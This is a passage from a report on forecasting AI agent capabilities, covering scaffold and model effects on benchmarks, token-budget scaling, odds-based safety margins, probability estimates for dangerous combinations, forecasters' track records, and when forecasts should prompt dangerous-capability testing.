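|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 (five of seven tasks) |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on software engineering and 16 points too low on hacking. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they might underestimate progress, because most of their data came from before models learned to reason at length. They also noted that few people had tried hard to improve Cybench results, so the small gap between their two Cybench forecasts was due as much to this lack of effort as to a limit on what scaffolds could add.

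Their forecast for simple scaffolds was even further off. They forecast a score of 54% on SWE-bench Verified, but a scaffold of about 100 lines has scored 76.8% with a Claude model from 2025. The comparison is rough, because that scaffold may have allowed more messages. But Pimpale and colleagues expected elaborate scaffolds to score 33 points higher than simple ones, and the actual gap was about 4, so a gap measured on one generation of models can nearly disappear in the next.

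### Predicting an untested pair of model and scaffold

Newer methods predict how a particular model will perform in a particular scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits an agent's ability into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added a term for the pair, using statistics developed for school exams:

log-odds of solving a task = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty

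If a model and a scaffold have each been tested in other combinations, a forecaster can add the estimated effect of each to predict how well they will perform together. Any additional effect specific to that pair is unknown until someone tests them together, so it becomes part of the forecast's margin of error.

Bulut left out some results from two public leaderboards, predicted them from the rest, and measured the average error in percentage points:

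| What the other results included | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the scaffold | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Only one of them | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Neither | 11.7 | 19.6 |

The SWE-bench errors in the first row are for model-scaffold pairs that nobody had tested together. Averaging the same model's other results did about as well, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of computer-terminal tasks, models accounted for 88% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 8% and pairs for 4%. Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds mattered more, but they studied a narrower range of models.

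This method works best when combinations perform about as well as their parts predict. In Bulut's simulations, the average error was about 5 points when the pair terms were small, and 14 to 15 points when they were about as large as the differences between models. The real leaderboards were closer to the first case. But a combination whose parts are useless separately and dangerous together has a very large pair term, so adding up the parts would badly underestimate what the combination can do. The leaderboards may also make pairs look more predictable than they are, because developers choose which pairs to submit and have little reason to submit ones that work poorly together.

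### Budgets, scaffolds and secret assets

Computing budgets are easier to extrapolate because they lie on a single scale. A tester can run the same model with 1, 2, 5 and 10 million tokens and plot its scores. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steep such a curve still is at the largest budget tested:

growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, its score rises by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens (3 / log₁₀ 2). At that rate it would score about 53% with 100 million tokens, provided the curve doesn't flatten first.

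Whether scores level off as the token budget grows depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues defined a plateau as a gain of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in the budget. On a set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, whereas scores on medical conversations had levelled off by 16,000. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, but nearly doubling a budget of 16 million added only 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark.

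The gain from larger budgets also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept improving. A curve from last year's model can therefore make this year's look weaker than it is, so forecasters need to measure a new curve for each model. They also need to measure it with the same feedback an attacker would get, because feedback affects the gain. On the expert-level academic questions, larger budgets added 15.5 points with feedback on each answer and 8.3 without it.

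Scaffolds don't lie on a scale of this kind, because a planner and a code runner differ in what they do, not in amount. The next important scaffold may also work in a way that no existing one does. Forecasters can use the gains from past scaffolds to estimate a range of possible surprises, but not a trend. The number of agents is a partial exception. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models a fixed budget that can go to one strong agent or be divided among several weaker ones, which puts both choices on the same scale. But the model covers how much computing each agent gets, not how well the team is designed.

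Goemans and colleagues also think budgets are the most promising area for forecasting and scaffolds are harder to forecast. They consider restricted assets harder still, because secrecy makes it difficult to measure even the present gain. Forecasters can't extend a trend without a first measurement. Testers could use a substitute, such as planting a flaw in a simulated network and comparing agents that know about it with agents that don't. That would measure how much one such secret helps an agent, but not how many secrets an attacker has.

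### Setting a safety margin

Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for combinations that testers miss, similar to the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023. The size of the margin can be based on how much more capable the tested models become with better support.

Gains in percentage points are hard to apply to other models, because a model at 90% can't gain 29 points. Expressing the gain as a multiple of the odds of success avoids this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% multiplied its odds by about 3.3. If the dangerous level were a 50% success rate (odds of 1), the developer should act when the tested odds reach 1/3.3, a score of 23%.

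The earlier sections contain several other gaps that can be converted in the same way:

| Model and enhancement | Before | After | Odds multiplied by | When to act if 50% is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, six enhancements | 6.7% | 12.2% | 1.9 | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best public scaffold | 33% | 62.2% | 3.3 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, three-role scaffold | 56% | 84% | 4.1 | 20% |
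| GPT-5.4-mini, scaffold written by a stronger model | 49% | 91% | 11 | 9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime scaffold | 5% | 71% | 47 | 2% |

These examples cover different tasks and aren't a fair sample, since researchers are more likely to publish large gains. Still, they show that no single margin suits every case. A developer whose margin allowed for a gain as large as Naptime's would have to act once a model scored 2%, and would therefore act on many models that never become dangerous. If the margin allowed only for a gain as large as AlphaCode's, the developer would have missed the other four cases.

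Testing each model at release and recording its best score on the same tasks a year later would give better data. With the gaps between these two scores for 20 models, a developer could use the largest gap as the margin. If the next model's gap came from the same distribution, the chance that it would exceed all 20 would be 1 in 21, or about 5%. Public leaderboards don't yet provide enough of these records. In Bulut's SWE-bench data, 93 of 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so their scores couldn't be compared across scaffolds. Terminal-Bench has better coverage, with 29 of 55 models in more than one scaffold.

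A margin based on one enhancement could also be too small when several are used together. In one case described by Davidson and colleagues, cleaned training data gave a compute-equivalent gain of at least 67 in maths, and taking the most common of many answers raised the gain to at least 2,000. The margin should therefore be based on the best complete system anyone has built around each model, rather than the best single enhancement.

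A margin based on odds also fails when a model scores zero, because any multiple of zero is zero. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, so multiplying its odds of success would have given no warning about the next model. Testers can partly solve this by scoring each step of an attack separately, which can reveal progress before the first complete success.

### Ten combinations and one missing part

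A margin doesn't give the chance that a particular combination will become dangerous within a year. For a combination that still lacks a part, that chance can be split into three:

- The missing part arrives within the year: 0.5.
- If it does, someone builds the combination: 0.6.
- If they build it, it works: 0.3.

Multiplying these invented numbers gives 0.09, or 9%. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened, so the third should be the chance that the combination works when the people likely to build it try, which may differ from the chance for a typical user.

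Suppose there are ten such combinations. If they are independent, the chance that none succeeds is 0.91¹⁰, or 39%, so the chance of at least one success is 61%. But if all ten need the same missing part, none can succeed unless it arrives. If it does, each has an 18% chance, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. Since the part has only a 50% chance of arriving, the overall chance of at least one success is 43%.

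The shared part raises the chance of a year with no dangerous combinations, but also of a year with several. The average number that succeed is 0.9 either way, but the chance of three or more is 5% if the combinations are independent and 13% if they share the part. A government that could handle only one new threat at a time should worry more if the combinations share the part, even though the chance of at least one succeeding is lower.

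Combinations can also share weaknesses. Suppose all ten rely on the same model to plan a long task, and whether they work depends only on how well it plans. The third probability then applies once to the whole group, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 15%. The assumptions about what the combinations share have lowered the estimate from 61% to 15%, with the three original numbers unchanged. Forecasters should therefore group combinations by the parts and models they need before adding up the risks.

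When combinations share a part, that part is especially worth watching. Here, its arrival doubles the chance of at least one success from 43% to 86%. If the combinations were independent, one part's arrival would raise the chance only from 61% to about 65%. The usefulness forecasts of Fink and colleagues can help identify such shared parts.

### How forecasters have done

The three probabilities often have to come from people's judgement, and people have recently underestimated how fast AI skills improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025, he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach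 3 hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He had expected progress to slow to somewhere between its older and newer rates, but it stayed at the faster one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when benchmark scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Pimpale and colleagues avoid the second mistake by using an S-shaped curve.

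The survey reported by Epoch AI is a partial exception. Its median predictions for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The largest miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. The median respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. That doesn't prove the 30% forecast wrong, but many respondents had argued that models wouldn't meaningfully help non-experts.

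Forecasts of AI capabilities in biology have been wrong in both directions. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters. Most expected AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

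In the laboratory trial in which novices worked with or without AI models, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how well the AI group would do. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete all three core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median of 40%, compared with 16% for superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests.

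In these two cases, forecasters expected a component to arrive later than it did and overestimated how well a combination would work. The troubleshooting test measured only a model's skill, while the trial also required a person to understand the advice and carry it out. If this pattern is general, the first of the three probabilities will tend to be too low and the third too high. Raising the first from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the 9% estimate to 14%, but also halving the third would reduce it to 7%. A forecaster who corrected only for the well-known tendency to underestimate AI would therefore overestimate the risk. However, one trial isn't enough to establish the second correction, which may not apply to software agents because they don't need a novice to carry out their work.

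Forecasts of harm are less reliable than forecasts of skill, because few of them have been checked against events. The median expert in the study by Williams and colleagues put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI did match them, yet the median forecaster surveyed later by Parry and colleagues put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. The two studies surveyed different groups and used slightly different definitions, but the contrast suggests that people may raise their estimates less than their earlier answers implied.

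In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Losses for 2031 won't be known for years, and even then nobody will be able to check the comparison directly, because only one of the two rates of progress will have occurred.

No group of forecasters is clearly the best. Superforecasters did better than experts on the laboratory trial but worse than AI experts in Todd's review. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions. It makes more sense to choose a method for each of the three probabilities. Trends in scores and prices can inform the first, and records of what people build can inform the second. For the third, a test of a similar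 combination is a better guide than a panel's opinion.

### When a forecast should trigger a test

A forecast is most useful when it leads to a test before the danger arrives. Goemans and colleagues think developers can't yet rely on forecasts for important safety decisions, and the errors above support that view. Developers shouldn't cancel a scheduled test because a forecast is low, but they can test earlier if it is high.

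Testers should plan around the early end of a forecast's range rather than its central date. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The best reported score passed that level by the end of 2025, so a tester who waited for the central date would have been about a year late. AISI spent five months building its hardest network, so work on a similar test would have to begin five months before the earliest plausible date.

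The arrival of a new shared part should also trigger a test, even if none is scheduled. So should a score far above its forecast, because it casts doubt on every other forecast from the same trend. Checking for such scores can be quick. Bulut estimated each agent's score on all 500 SWE-bench tasks to within 3.2 points on average by using only 25 tasks, chosen for each agent with the difficulty adjusted along the way. A developer could run a short test like this on every new model and scaffold and reserve longer tests for those whose scores exceed the safety margin.

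The more a test costs, the more likely a danger must be to justify running it. Suppose a test would always find a dangerous combination, and finding it early would prevent $1 million in damage. A $4,000 software test is worth running if the chance of danger is above 0.4%, so a 9% forecast justifies it. A $500,000 laboratory trial would need a chance above 50%. It wouldn't be worth running for one of the ten combinations at 9%, but if their shared part arrived and a single trial could cover all ten, the 86% chance of at least one success would justify it. If the possible damage were $100 million, the trial would be worthwhile above 0.5%, and the developer shouldn't wait for the part to arrive before preparing the trial.
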